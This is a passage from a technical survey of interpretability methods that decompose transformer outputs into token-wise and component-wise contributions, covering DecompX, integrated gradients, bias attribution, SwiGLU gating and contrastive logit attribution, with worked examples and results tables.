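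None of these numbers predicts how much the output changes when a piece is removed. In the first example, removing the piece 3 lowers the output from 0.84 to −0.05. This drop of 0.89 is far smaller than the contributions calculated from the two lines, 2.52 and 3.25.

If every piece must be multiplied by the same constant with nothing left over, the line through the origin is the only option, and the constant is g(s)/s (for nonzero s). But the analyst chooses these requirements. The tangent can leave a remainder, and Shapley values can multiply different pieces by different constants.

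With ReLU, the tangent and the line through the origin coincide, because each half of the function is a straight line that meets the origin. The pieces 3 and −2 keep their values because their total is positive, while pieces with a negative total become zero. The choice between the two lines therefore doesn't matter for a method restricted to such piecewise-linear functions. Using a line at all still needs justification, since Shapley values would split ReLU's output of 1 into 2 and −1. They would also give "cat" −0.5 and "sat" +0.5 in the unit that "cat" switched off, where the line gives zero to each.

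### DecompX, step by step

DecompX uses the line through the origin. Modarressi and colleagues designed it to carry a vector for each pair of position and input token, so that no contribution is reduced to a single number before the end of the network.

Let xᵢ[k] be the part of the vector at position i that comes from input token k. Before the first layer, xᵢ[i] is the whole vector and every other part is zero. Leaving the biases aside for the moment, one BERT layer then updates the parts as follows:

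    aᵢ[k] = xᵢ[k] + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ xⱼ[k] W_Vʰ W_Oʰ
    uᵢ[k] = ((aᵢ[k] − μ(aᵢ[k])) / σ(aᵢ)) ⊙ γ₁
    pᵢ[k] = uᵢ[k] W_in
    hᵢ[k] = (g(pᵢ) / pᵢ) ⊙ pᵢ[k]
    zᵢ[k] = uᵢ[k] + hᵢ[k] W_out
    x′ᵢ[k] = ((zᵢ[k] − μ(zᵢ[k])) / σ(zᵢ)) ⊙ γ₂

A symbol without [k] stands for the total over all tokens, as the model computed it. The first line covers attention and the residual connection. It sums over positions j as well as heads, because by the second layer token k may have reached position i through several positions. The second line applies normalization with a frozen scale. The next two lines take the parts into the hidden layer and multiply each hidden coordinate by its slope. The last two return the parts to the original size, add the second residual connection and normalize again.

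The next layer takes x′ᵢ[k] as input, so the procedure doesn't need rollout, which multiplies contribution matrices. Opposite contributions from the same token can cancel because the sum over h and j in the first line adds vectors instead of scores.

DecompX takes more memory than running the model alone because it carries a vector for each pair of tokens. For a 128-token input, the model keeps 128 vectors per layer, while DecompX keeps 128 × 128, or 16,384.

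Then there are the biases. A transformer adds a trained bias vector in nearly every step, and together they aren't small. According to Mickus and colleagues, the biases and the means that normalization subtracts make up as much as 23 percent of BERT's output vector by their μ score, and in layer 11 they outweigh every other term. DecompX distributes each bias vector b among the tokens, in proportion to the absolute dot product of b with each token's current vector:

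    token k receives ωₖ b,   where ωₖ = |b · xᵢ[k]| / Σₘ |b · xᵢ[m]|

Here xᵢ[k] is the token's part at the step where the bias is added. A token whose vector is long and lies along the bias gets a large share of it, and a token whose vector is zero at this position gets none.

This rule keeps the sum exact, but it is a convention. The model adds the same bias for every sentence, so the bias arguably belongs to no token. The shares also depend on how the tokenizer splits words. Suppose two halves of one word have dot products of 3 and −1 with the bias, and another word has 2. If the analyst scores the halves separately, they receive 4/6 of the bias in total. If the analyst adds their vectors first, the dot product is 2 and the word receives half.

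### Integrated gradients in a single layer

In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues extended norm-based analysis to the feed-forward network by applying integrated gradients to each hidden coordinate, with zero as the baseline. They treated the bias as another term in the pre-activation, so it receives its own share of the output, separate from the tokens' shares.

Kobayashi and colleagues describe their method as free of approximation and say that DecompX uses a "coarse linear approximation". The identity above makes that contrast hard to maintain, because integrated gradients from zero and DecompX's line produce the same numbers when given the same pieces. The methods differ in how they treat biases and in scope, since DecompX decomposes the whole model and Kobayashi and colleagues decompose one layer at a time. They leave the question of how DecompX's approximation would affect their results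 to future work, but for the activation function the answer already follows from the algebra.

Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically and warn that their method would require a lot of computing resources for models with billions of parameters. The identity gives the same result without integration, by dividing g(s) by s, but the analyst would still have to store a vector for each pair of tokens.

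The main reason for choosing integrated gradients over Shapley values was speed. On BERT-tiny, the smallest model in the family, estimating Shapley values for a 15-token input took more than 15 minutes even with a sampling method, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On 10 short inputs, the two methods gave similar estimates of how much each part of the layer changes the balance between tokens. This is reassuring about averages, but BERT-tiny has only two layers, and the methods could still disagree about particular tokens.

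### How feed-forward networks change the balance between tokens

With this method, Kobayashi and colleagues studied eleven BERT and RoBERTa models and two small next-token predictors, GPT-2 and OPT. They computed a matrix of contribution norms before and after each part of the layer, ranked all the entries in each matrix, and used 1 minus the rank correlation as a measure of change. A value of 0 means that a part left the ranking as it was. Averaged over layers, on the same Wikipedia sequences as in their earlier studies, the changes were:

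| Part of the layer | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

In BERT-base, the feed-forward networks in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In GPT-2, the early layers did.

Subtracting the contribution matrix before the feed-forward network from the one after it shows which pairs of tokens gain. Many of the pairs with the largest increases are related in some way. In BERT's first layer, they include "soap" with "opera" and the two halves of "transcend". In GPT-2's third layer, the network increases the contribution of "rather" to "than". In layer 11 of BERT, eight of the top ten pairs are two occurrences of the same token, such as "highway". In BERT's last layer, when the input is "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a masked word, the network increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the mask.

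In BERT, the increases hardly correlate with a standard measure of word co-occurrence (0.06 to 0.14, depending on the layer), so the networks probably aren't just strengthening words that often occur together. The linguistic categories are weaker evidence, because Kobayashi and colleagues drew them up after looking at pairs with high scores, and one author labelled the top 50 pairs in each layer by hand. The random and adjacent pairs they labelled for comparison looked different, so the categories describe something real about the highest-scoring pairs, but they don't show what the networks do to the thousands of others.

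The residual connection undoes much of the change by the end of the layer. In most layers, the vector it carries past the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two moves the ranking back towards where it was. This effect is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the networks change the ranking more.

Normalization then removes more of the change, since its gain shrinks the extreme coordinates of the network's output. In the layers with a large feed-forward effect, the correlation between a coordinate's gain and its average output size ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT models and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 percent of coordinates with the smallest gain (about 8 of 768), the average change due to the feed-forward network fell by more than half in BERT (to 0.09)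 and nearly to zero in GPT-2 (0.02).

They suspect that these coordinates hold "flags" for possible changes in how tokens mix, which the normalization usually weakens, and they see this as a sign of redundancy in the layer. Their score is an L2 norm, which a handful of extreme values can dominate, so some of the feed-forward effect, and of its later cancellation, may come from the choice of norm. Repeating the analysis with an L1 score would help to test this.

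### ReLU models and the effect of biases

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, restrict the problem to ReLU. If the attention weights and normalization scales are frozen, and each hidden unit is either on (multiplied by 1) or off (multiplied by 0), then any vector in the network is a sum of matrices applied to the input vectors and the biases:

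    h = Σₖ xₖ Mₖ + Σₗ bₗ Nₗ

The matrices Mₖ and Nₗ depend on the sentence but are constant for any given one. Yang and colleagues prove that only one decomposition then assigns each input vector entirely to its own token and respects addition and matrix multiplication. Respecting addition means that a token's contribution to a sum equals the sum of its contributions to each term.

The proof correctly shows that a linear function has one natural decomposition, but the important choices come earlier, when the analyst makes the transformer linear by freezing the weights, the scales and the on–off pattern. The same theorem would apply to a GELU network frozen with the slopes g(s)/s. Unlike these slopes, ReLU's multipliers stay correct for small changes in the pre-activation as long as no unit switches, so the terms add up at this input and also describe how the unit behaves near it.

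Yang and colleagues see a problem with giving the biases their own term in the decomposition. If a unit has a bias of 1, it would output 1 without any contribution from the tokens. If "cat" then adds 1 and "sat" adds −3, the total is −1, so the unit switches off and every term becomes zero, including the bias's. The tokens have changed the output from 1 to 0, but the decomposition attributes none of this change to them.

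Their improved version fixes the bias's contribution at ReLU(bias), whatever the tokens do, and divides the correction among the tokens. They consider two sets of shares, one in proportion to the size of each token's piece and the other keeping its sign:

| Rule | "cat" (1) | "sat" (−3) | Bias (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias as its own piece | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias shared out before the activation, as in DecompX | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
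| Fixed bias, shares by size | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed bias, shares with signs | 0.50 | −1.50 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, both pieces are multiplied by 0.5, the average slope of ReLU between 1, the unit's input with the bias alone, and −1, its full input. The signed rule is therefore integrated gradients again, with the bias as the baseline instead of zero. The baseline defines what "no contribution" means, and a unit that receives only its bias arguably represents an absent sentence better than a unit that receives nothing.

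Yang and colleagues prove that only the signed shares keep a group's contribution the same however the analyst groups the other tokens. But when the tokens' pieces nearly cancel, computing these shares requires dividing by a number close to zero, so Yang and colleagues use shares by size below a threshold. The difficulty must be numerical, because the slope in the pattern above always lies between 0 and 1.

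They tested the method on review classifiers and on an English-to-German translation model. The classifiers were RoBERTa models, which normally use GELU, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with ReLU during fine-tuning. The scores therefore concern a modified RoBERTa. The table gives the drop in the probability of the model's own output, in percentage points, after deleting the tokens that a method ranks highest (a fifth of the tokens in a review, four tokens in translation):

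| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 20.1 | 19.8 | – |
| Integrated gradients over the whole model | 43.6 | 30.6 | 68.2 |
| The same, with frozen weights and scales | 45.6 | 46.1 | 67.9 |
| Deleting one token at a time | 53.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, bias as its own term | 48.9 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, fixed bias | 57.7 | 87.1 | 68.0 |

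Changing only how the bias is treated adds 8.8 points on SST-2 and 5.5 on IMDB, which are large gains for a term that earlier methods tended to ignore. In translation, the change adds one point, and the simpler method of deleting one token at a time does slightly better.

The third row matters for all the methods in this family because it isolates the effect of freezing. Ignoring how tokens influence the attention weights and scales improved the scores on reviews, by a wide margin on IMDB, and barely worsened them in translation. Yang and colleagues also compared the gradients that reach the input through the frozen quantities with those that arrive by other routes. On SST-2 the norms were 0.0006 and 10.35, so the frozen routes hardly matter there. In translation they were 2.26 and 15.05, so the frozen routes are no longer negligible. Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes,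 and deleting a word may shift the attention weights far more than one would expect from the gradient.

### Gated networks in recent models

Most current language models no longer use the feed-forward network that these methods were built for. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, work with the design that they find in most competitive models, which is called SwiGLU. It computes two totals for each hidden unit, a gate G and a value U, and multiplies them after applying a smooth activation function to the gate:

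    output of the unit = SiLU(G) · U,   where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gate and the value are both sums over tokens, so the analyst has to divide a product among the tokens. Suppose "cat" supplies all of a gate of 2 and "sat" supplies all of a value of 3. The activation function turns the gate into 1.76, so the unit's output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If the analyst freezes the gate, as one freezes an attention weight, the whole output is attributed to "sat". Freezing the value instead attributes it all to "cat". Deleting either word would reduce the output to zero, so there is a case for crediting either one with all of it.

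Switching to a piecewise-linear activation no longer helps. Even with ReLU in place of SiLU, an open gate leaves G · U, a product of two sums, which isn't linear in any region. Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the functions their method covers, but their formula takes a single total and would have to be extended to take two. Integrated gradients from zero would then give about 2.94 to "cat" and 2.34 to "sat", which is another exact split.

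Jantsch and colleagues solve this with an explicit weight. They compute one set of contributions through the value, with the gate frozen, and another through the gate, dividing the activation by the pre-activation as with the line through the origin. They then take a weighted average of the two. They treat attention similarly, giving part of the credit to the queries and keys that determined the attention weights. By default, half the credit goes to the values and half to the gates, queries and keys.

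They also varied these weights on factual sentences for the model to complete. Scores for input tokens were most faithful when 50 to 70 percent of the weight went to the value side. The best share was about 20 percent for scoring attention heads and individual hidden units. They split the weight evenly as a compromise between the two uses.

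## Splitting by component instead of by token

Every token-wise method needs a rule for dividing a feed-forward network's output among the input words. An analyst who groups the pieces by component can leave that output whole. Mickus and colleagues took this route with BERT in 2022 and wrote the final vector at each position as a sum of four terms:

    e = i + h + f + c

The term i comes from the input embedding, h from the attention sublayers of all layers, f from all the feed-forward networks, and c from the biases and the means that normalization subtracts. (The letters follow their paper, so f is not the transformed vector f(x) here, and h is not a head.)

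### Deriving the four terms

One post-LN layer is enough to see how the terms arise. Let x be the vector that enters at some position, a the attention output there without its biases, and p the feed-forward output without its last bias, b_out. The attention biases combine into one fixed vector, b_A. The first bias of the feed-forward network acts inside the activation function, so it stays part of p. With m₁ and m₂ for the means that the two normalizations subtract from every coordinate, the layer computes

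    u  = ((x + a + b_A − m₁) / σ₁) ⊙ γ₁ + β₁
    x′ = ((u + p + b_out − m₂) / σ₂) ⊙ γ₂ + β₂

With the scales frozen, inserting the first line into the second and sorting the pieces by source gives

    i = x ⊙ γ₁ ⊙ γ₂ / (σ₁σ₂)
    h = a ⊙ γ₁ ⊙ γ₂ / (σ₁σ₂)
    f = p ⊙ γ₂ / σ₂
    c = (b_A − m₁) ⊙ γ₁ ⊙ γ₂ / (σ₁σ₂) + (β₁ + b_out − m₂) ⊙ γ₂ / σ₂ + β₂

Both normalizations multiply the attention output by their gains and scales, but only the second does this to the feed-forward output. Each later layer multiplies all existing terms by the gains and scales of its two normalizations and adds its own outputs to h, f and c. In BERT-base, the first attention output goes through 24 normalizations and the last feed-forward output through one. The input embedding goes through 25, because BERT also normalizes it before the first layer.

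Mickus and colleagues compared the sum of the four terms with the vectors BERT computed, and the coordinates agreed to within 10⁻⁷. That difference is about the size of a rounding error, so the comparison confirms the algebra and the code. It doesn't show whether these four terms are a useful way to divide the vector.

### How the scales build up

The formulas in *ResiDual* (2023) show that only one normalization follows the running sum in a pre-LN network, so every component's output gets the same gain and scale, whichever layer it came from. In a post-LN network, the weight of a component's output depends on how many normalizations follow it.

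Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* because post-LN translation models are harder to train. They measured how much each sublayer's result depends on its own new output and on the outputs of earlier sublayers. At the start of training, the results in a pre-LN model depended about equally on all of these outputs. In a post-LN model, they depended most on the newest output, and at the end of training they still depended on it more than in the pre-LN model.

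Suppose that all gains are 1 and that every sublayer adds a vector with the same variance as its normalized input and uncorrelated with it. In a post-LN network, the last sublayer then supplies half of the final variance, the one before it a quarter, and so on. After 24 sublayers, less than a ten-millionth comes from the input embedding. In a pre-LN network where the embedding and all 24 outputs have equal variance, each of these 25 vectors supplies 4 percent. In BERT, the share from earlier components shrinks much more slowly than in the post-LN example, because attention outputs have small norms compared with the vectors they are added to.

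### How large each term is in BERT

Mickus and colleagues used μ, their normalized dot product, to score the terms in BERT-base on the sample of parliamentary proceedings from their regression test. The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 by the last layer. The feed-forward term scores 0.4 or more across most layers. The attention term doesn't average above 0.3 in any layer, which is barely more than the biases, which reach 23 percent of the output.

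Mickus and colleagues don't expect the bias term to mean anything. It consists of fixed vectors, and only the scales and means that multiply them vary with the input. In BERT-base, it therefore spans at most 50 of the 768 dimensions, two for each of the 25 normalizations. They suggest that it pushes all of BERT's vectors towards the same region, which would help explain why vectors for different words point in similar directions.

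Mickus and colleagues also caution that attention's low score is probably affected by the order of components. The feed-forward network comes last in each layer, so its outputs go through fewer normalizations than the attention outputs do. Within a layer, however, the difference is a single factor, γ₁/σ₁, and the normalizations in later layers reduce early outputs of both kinds alike. Since γ₁/σ₁ can be above or below 1, counting normalizations doesn't show how much of the low score this factor explains, and Mickus and colleagues don't report measuring it.

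Two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one for recognizing names and one for answering questions, had much smaller input and bias terms than the original. The feed-forward term appeared to dominate their final vectors. But Mickus and colleagues correlated each fine-tuned model's scores with the original's and found that the attention term had changed the most. In the name-recognition model, the changes were mainly in layer 8 and above. In the question-answering model, the attention term had already changed considerably in the first layer.

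### Predicting masked words from single terms

A large term could still contain little useful information, so Mickus and colleagues tested how well masked words could be predicted from each term. They selected 15 percent of the tokens in their sample and, as in BERT's training, replaced 80 percent of these with MASK, replaced 10 percent with a random token and left 10 percent unchanged. They then predicted each selected token's original identity from one term or from the sum of several.

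They did this in two ways. One used BERT's own output projection, which turns a final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry. The other used a new linear classifier, trained on the chosen terms. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs for the new classifier:

| Terms | BERT's own projection | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| i | 3.08 | 15.06 |
| h | 39.64 | 49.28 |
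| f | 1.36 | 53.77 |
| c | 4.44 | 9.72 |
| h + f | 22.20 | 55.51 |
| h + c | 35.69 | 49.04 |
| f + c | 48.78 | 53.69 |
| h + f + c | 57.17 | 55.53 |
| All four | 57.33 | 55.69 |

BERT's own projection names the right token from the feed-forward term in only 1.36 percent of cases, well below the 6 percent it would get by always answering "the". The new classifier names the right token from the same vectors in 53.77 percent of cases, more than it does from any other single term.

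Adding the biases closes about nine tenths of this gap, even though they predict almost nothing by themselves. The new classifier gains nothing from them. Mickus and colleagues conclude that BERT's projection depends heavily on having f and c together. The likely reason is that f contains a large offset, roughly the same for every input, which c cancels. Here are some invented scores for a vocabulary of three words:

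| | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, when the answer is "cat" | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| f, when the answer is "dog" | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| c, in both cases | 0 | 0 | −8 |

With f alone, "the" scores highest both times, whereas f + c gives the right answer in both cases. A classifier trained on f alone can also get both right, because it can learn to subtract 8 from the score for "the". BERT is more complicated than this example because its output stage has a small nonlinear layer before the vocabulary matrix, but a missing offset would disrupt that layer too.

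A low score through the model's own projection therefore doesn't show that a term lacks information. BERT learned the projection for the full sum, and a single term may be far from the inputs the projection was trained on. This also makes it hard to measure how much a term adds. Adding f to h lowers the accuracy from 39.64 to 22.20 percent, while adding f to h + c raises it from 35.69 to 57.17 percent.

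A newly trained classifier can show that a linear map can extract the answer from a term, but not that BERT extracts it in the same way. Even with only the bias term, the classifier is right 9.72 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for always answering "the". The scales and means evidently contain some trace of the missing word, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them to predict words.

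Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, faced the same choice when they used this decomposition to study Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on a 15-layer post-LN transformer. To find which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer, they set all later sublayer outputs to zero but kept the later gains, because these also multiply every earlier piece. They recomputed the means and scales for the shortened sum, whereas Mickus and colleagues kept those from the full run.

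Sandmann and colleagues rejected the usual kind of trained readout, which learns to reproduce the final layer's output, because it would tend to hide the puzzles that interested them: those that a middle layer solves and the final layer gets wrong. Mickus and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifiers on the true words. In the chess network, keeping or dropping the normalization biases of later layers changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. This is a milder test than removing c from BERT, because Sandmann and colleagues always kept the biases of the layers they were reading.

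### Word senses and names

On masked words, f is the most informative single term for a trained classifier. For telling apart the senses of a word, such as a river bank and a savings bank, the order is reversed. Mickus and colleagues tested this on SemCor, a corpus in which people have labelled words with their senses. They trained a small two-layer network with a separate second layer for each dictionary word. These are the accuracies in percent, again averaged over five runs:

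| Terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| i | 58.09 |
| h | 66.68 |
| f | 64.62 |
| c | 57.32 |
| i + h + c (without f) | 66.69 |
| i + f + c (without h) | 64.47 |
| All four | 65.95 |

Always choosing a word's most frequent sense would give 57 percent, so the input and bias terms are almost useless here. Attention alone does better than the full vector by only 0.7 points, but that is several times the variation between training runs. It can do better because a classifier that receives only the sum can't remove f when f makes the task harder. A simpler method, which gives each word the most common label among the five nearest vectors for the same word, produced the same order, with 64.07 for h, 63.94 for the full vector and 62.45 for f.

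On a small dataset for recognizing names, h also scored higher than f, 32.91 against 30.76 out of 100. After fine-tuning on another set of names, the difference shrank to 0.60 points (39.28 against 38.68), which is within the variation between runs.

A term's size is thus a poor guide to its usefulness. The feed-forward term has the higher μ score in most layers, but it improves performance on one of these tasks and slightly hurts performance on another.

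### Terms that depend on one another

Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that their four terms are not independent, since the scale factors that multiply them depend on the earlier vectors. They also call the feed-forward term the main remaining "black box", because the decomposition gives the sum of the networks' outputs without explaining how the networks produced them.

They defend their approach by citing earlier findings that transformer layers can to some extent be swapped, and that extra computations can be inserted between them. If so, describing a sublayer by what it adds to the total seems reasonable. But these findings are evidence of partial independence at most, and in the derivation the feed-forward term depends on attention through more than the scales. The feed-forward output is p = g(u W_in + b_in) W_out, and u already includes the attention output a, so deleting attention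 would remove h and also change f.

### Does a small share make attention less central?

Mickus and colleagues infer "a less central place for attention-based studies" from attention's share of at most 30 percent. They ask whether anyone could explain what transformers do by looking solely at attention. Nobody could, but that would also be true if attention's share were 60 percent. The claim that attention-based studies deserve a less central place is harder to defend, because feed-forward networks work on information that attention has already moved between tokens.

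Without attention, a feed-forward network's input would depend only on the current token and its position. All the context in f must therefore come from attention in the same layer or an earlier one.

On masked-word prediction, a BERT without attention could score about 15 percent. It could copy the 10 percent of selected tokens that were left unchanged and answer "the" for the 80 percent replaced with MASK, which would be right for about 6 percent of those. The classifier trained on the input term alone scores 15.06 percent. The one trained on the feed-forward term scores 53.77 percent, nearly 39 points higher, and practically all of that difference depends on context that attention supplied.

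A small example shows how the μ score can miss this. Leave out normalization and let the input be (1, 0, 0). Attention adds (0, 0.2, 0), and the feed-forward network multiplies the second coordinate by ten and writes the result into the third:

| Term | Vector | μ | Vector if attention adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Attention | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.01 | (0, 0, 0) |
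| Feed-forward | (0, 0, 2) | 0.79 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (1, 0.2, 2) | 1.00 | (1, 0, 0) |

Attention scores 1 percent, but removing it would also remove the feed-forward term. Attention also depends on earlier feed-forward networks, since in layer 5 it moves vectors that four of them have already changed. Part of h therefore comes from those networks. The decomposition assigns each piece to the component that produced it last, regardless of the input that component received.

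*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows the same pattern in a real language model, using prompts that forbid a certain word. Where the model obeyed, the feed-forward networks contributed +9.7 to the forbidden word's logit and attention contributed −1.2. Where it used the word anyway, the figures were +12.4 and −0.8. Without the instruction, the two groups of prompts had nearly identical contributions. The instruction comes before the position where the model chooses the word, so it can only have affected the feed-forward networks there through attention, even though attention's own contribution looks small in both cases.

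Deleting parts of the attention mechanism is a more direct test. In Leela Chess Zero, Jenner and colleagues (2024) set to zero the attention weight of one square for one other square in a single head, which had an outsized effect on the odds of the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated this on puzzles that a middle layer had solved but the final output got wrong, and found a similar but somewhat smaller effect. The feed-forward networks also matter in these puzzles. After the last attention sublayer, 63.4 percent of the puzzles were still solved, so in most cases the final feed-forward network replaced the right move.

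The component-wise split can also mislead when a term's name suggests an origin in the input. *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) compared it with a token-wise split in translation decoders. The component-wise "target" term contains the outputs of the attention sublayers that read the translation so far, while the token-wise "target" term contains everything that originated in those words, including what the feed-forward networks computed from it. For each of six models, the study tested whether changes in the term's direction during training correlated with changes in translation quality. One model had the second-highest correlation under the component-wise split and by far the lowest under the token-wise split. Another model showed the reverse, although results also varied between training runs of the same model.

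Newer methods try to measure what feed-forward networks use from attention. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) splits each hidden unit's pre-activation into contributions from the embeddings, earlier attention outputs, earlier feed-forward units and biases. It then replaces components with their average values to test whether a few high-scoring ones are enough to determine the unit's behavior. This approach treats attention as an input to the feed-forward networks instead of comparing the two by their shares of the final vector.

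*DePass* (2025) carries each component's piece through all the later normalizations, attention sublayers and feed-forward networks, with the attention weights frozen. Attention's contribution then also includes what later feed-forward networks compute from its output. This again requires choosing how to divide the result of a nonlinear function among several pieces, a choice Mickus and colleagues avoided by leaving the feed-forward term whole.

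## Connecting contributions to a prediction

The scores discussed so far mostly measure how much a piece contributes to a hidden vector, but an analyst usually wants to know why the model chose a particular word. A piece can make up most of the final hidden vector and still have no effect on that word's logit, because the logit depends on the vector only through its dot product with the word's output embedding.

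Let o_w be the column of the unembedding matrix W_U that belongs to the word w. Leaving GPT-2's final normalization aside for the moment, the logit of w is the dot product of the final vector with o_w. Dot products distribute over sums, so if the final vector is c₁ + … + cₘ, then

    logit(w) = c₁ · o_w + c₂ · o_w + … + cₘ · o_w

Each term is the amount one piece adds to the word's logit, or subtracts if negative. The pieces (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (1, 2) from the earlier comparison of scores add up to (2, 2). If the word's vector is (0, 1), they contribute 0, 0 and 2. The first two pieces make up 80 percent of the summed norms but contribute nothing to this logit. ALTI assigns its whole score to the third piece, which is right for this word, but the score would be the same for every other word. For a word with the vector (1, 0), the amounts would be 5, −4 and 1, and the third piece would have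 the smallest effect.

These amounts capture the full contribution only for pieces of the final vector. In a pre-LN model, an early layer's output also has a dot product with o_w, because the output stays in the running sum until the end. Jantsch and colleagues point out that this direct contribution leaves out the output's indirect effects through later layers, so direct contributions are less informative about early layers.

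### Why one word and not another

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The contributions to it are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every column of W_U would change how much each piece contributes to every logit without changing the model's predictions.

Comparing two words removes this problem. Yin and Neubig proposed such comparisons for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). A contrastive explanation says why the model preferred a target word to some alternative, called the foil. For logit contributions, the contrastive score of a piece c is

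    c · o_target − c · o_foil

Suppose the target's vector is (0, 1) and the foil's is (0.2, 0.5):

| Piece | Adds to target | Adds to foil | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| (−4, 0) | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The piece (5, 0) adds nothing to the target's logit but counts against the target because it raises the foil's logit. The piece (−4, 0) helps the target as much as (1, 2) does.

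Contrastive scores add up to the difference between the two words' logits, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2 percent and "have" 0.1 percent after "A report about the Impressionists". The ratio is 22 and its logarithm is 3.1, so the contributions must add up to 3.1.

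### Logit and ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues describe their approach as "combining the residual stream analysis perspective with the attention decomposition". From the residual-stream view they take the final vector as a sum of the embedding and all the attention and feed-forward outputs. They then split each attention output by position, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done. With biases omitted, the logit of w at position i is

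    logit(w) = xᵢ⁰ · o_w + Σₗ Σⱼ cᵢⱼˡ · o_w + Σₗ FFNˡ · o_w

Here cᵢⱼˡ is the contribution vector of position j in layer l, summed over heads, and FFNˡ is the output of that layer's feed-forward network at position i. GPT-2 applies normalization before attention, so each cᵢⱼˡ depends on the frozen scale of that normalization in addition to the quantities frozen in BERT.

The simpler of their two methods, called Logit, adds up what each position contributes through attention over all the layers. It treats the vector at the position of "report" as if it contained only "report" throughout. The other method, ALTI-Logit, traces each contribution back to the input tokens already mixed into that position. If R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the rollout of ALTI's contribution matrices up to the layer below, the score of input token s is

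    Σₗ Σⱼ (cᵢⱼˡ · o_w) · R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾[j, s]

In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Since each row of R sums to 1, tracing moves credit between tokens without changing the total.

Unlike ALTI, this method can show that a token counts against a word, because dot products can be negative. But the tracing has the same weakness as rollout: "upon" is credited with its share of whatever a position adds, even if the head used only the rest of that position's vector. The contributions of all the tokens in a position's vector also have the same sign.

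ALTI-Logit does not split the feed-forward terms among the input tokens, so the token scores leave them out. Ferrando and colleagues instead split these terms by hidden unit. This needs no rule for the activation function, because the feed-forward network's output is already a sum with one vector per unit. In GPT-2 Small, one unit raises the scores of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", for example "movie" over "movies". Another does the same for plural nouns after "these" or "those". Both units respond to the determiner, but ALTI-Logit's score for the determiner excludes their contributions.

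### Finding the word that decides the grammar

Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores on sentences in which a known word determines the right continuation. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical acceptability, such as "Karla could listen to herself" and "Karla could listen to himself", where the deciding word is "Karla". SVA tests agreement between a verb and a distant subject, with misleading nouns in between. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a text that mentions Yvette and Angie, and then reads that Yvette decided to give a banana to someone. It should predict "Angie".

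All scores were contrastive, with the right word as the target and the wrong one as the foil. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 if it ranks a deciding word first, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on. These are the averages over nine BLiMP subsets, four SVA subsets and IOI for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion):

| Method | Small, BLiMP | Small, SVA | Small, IOI | XL, BLiMP | XL, SVA | XL, IOI |
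|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Deleting a token | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently align better with the linguistic evidence than the alternatives do, and they report similar results for GPT-2 Large, OPT-125M and two BLOOM models. The averages support this conclusion, but scores vary a lot between constructions. In one set of passive sentences, such as "Gerald is hated by the teachers", the gradient norm scores 0.75 with GPT-2 Small and ALTI-Logit scores 0.50. On sentences where "even" rules out "ever", ALTI-Logit scores 0.42, worse than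 a random ranking (0.60).

Tracing helps when the deciding word is far away. In SVA, where that word comes 8 to 16 tokens earlier on average, ALTI-Logit clearly beats Logit in both models. Tracing makes the result worse when the deciding word is a determiner one or two tokens back; for GPT-2 XL, the average over the four determiner subsets falls from 0.76 to 0.55. This may be due to the weakness of rollout, since some of the determiner's credit goes to earlier words.

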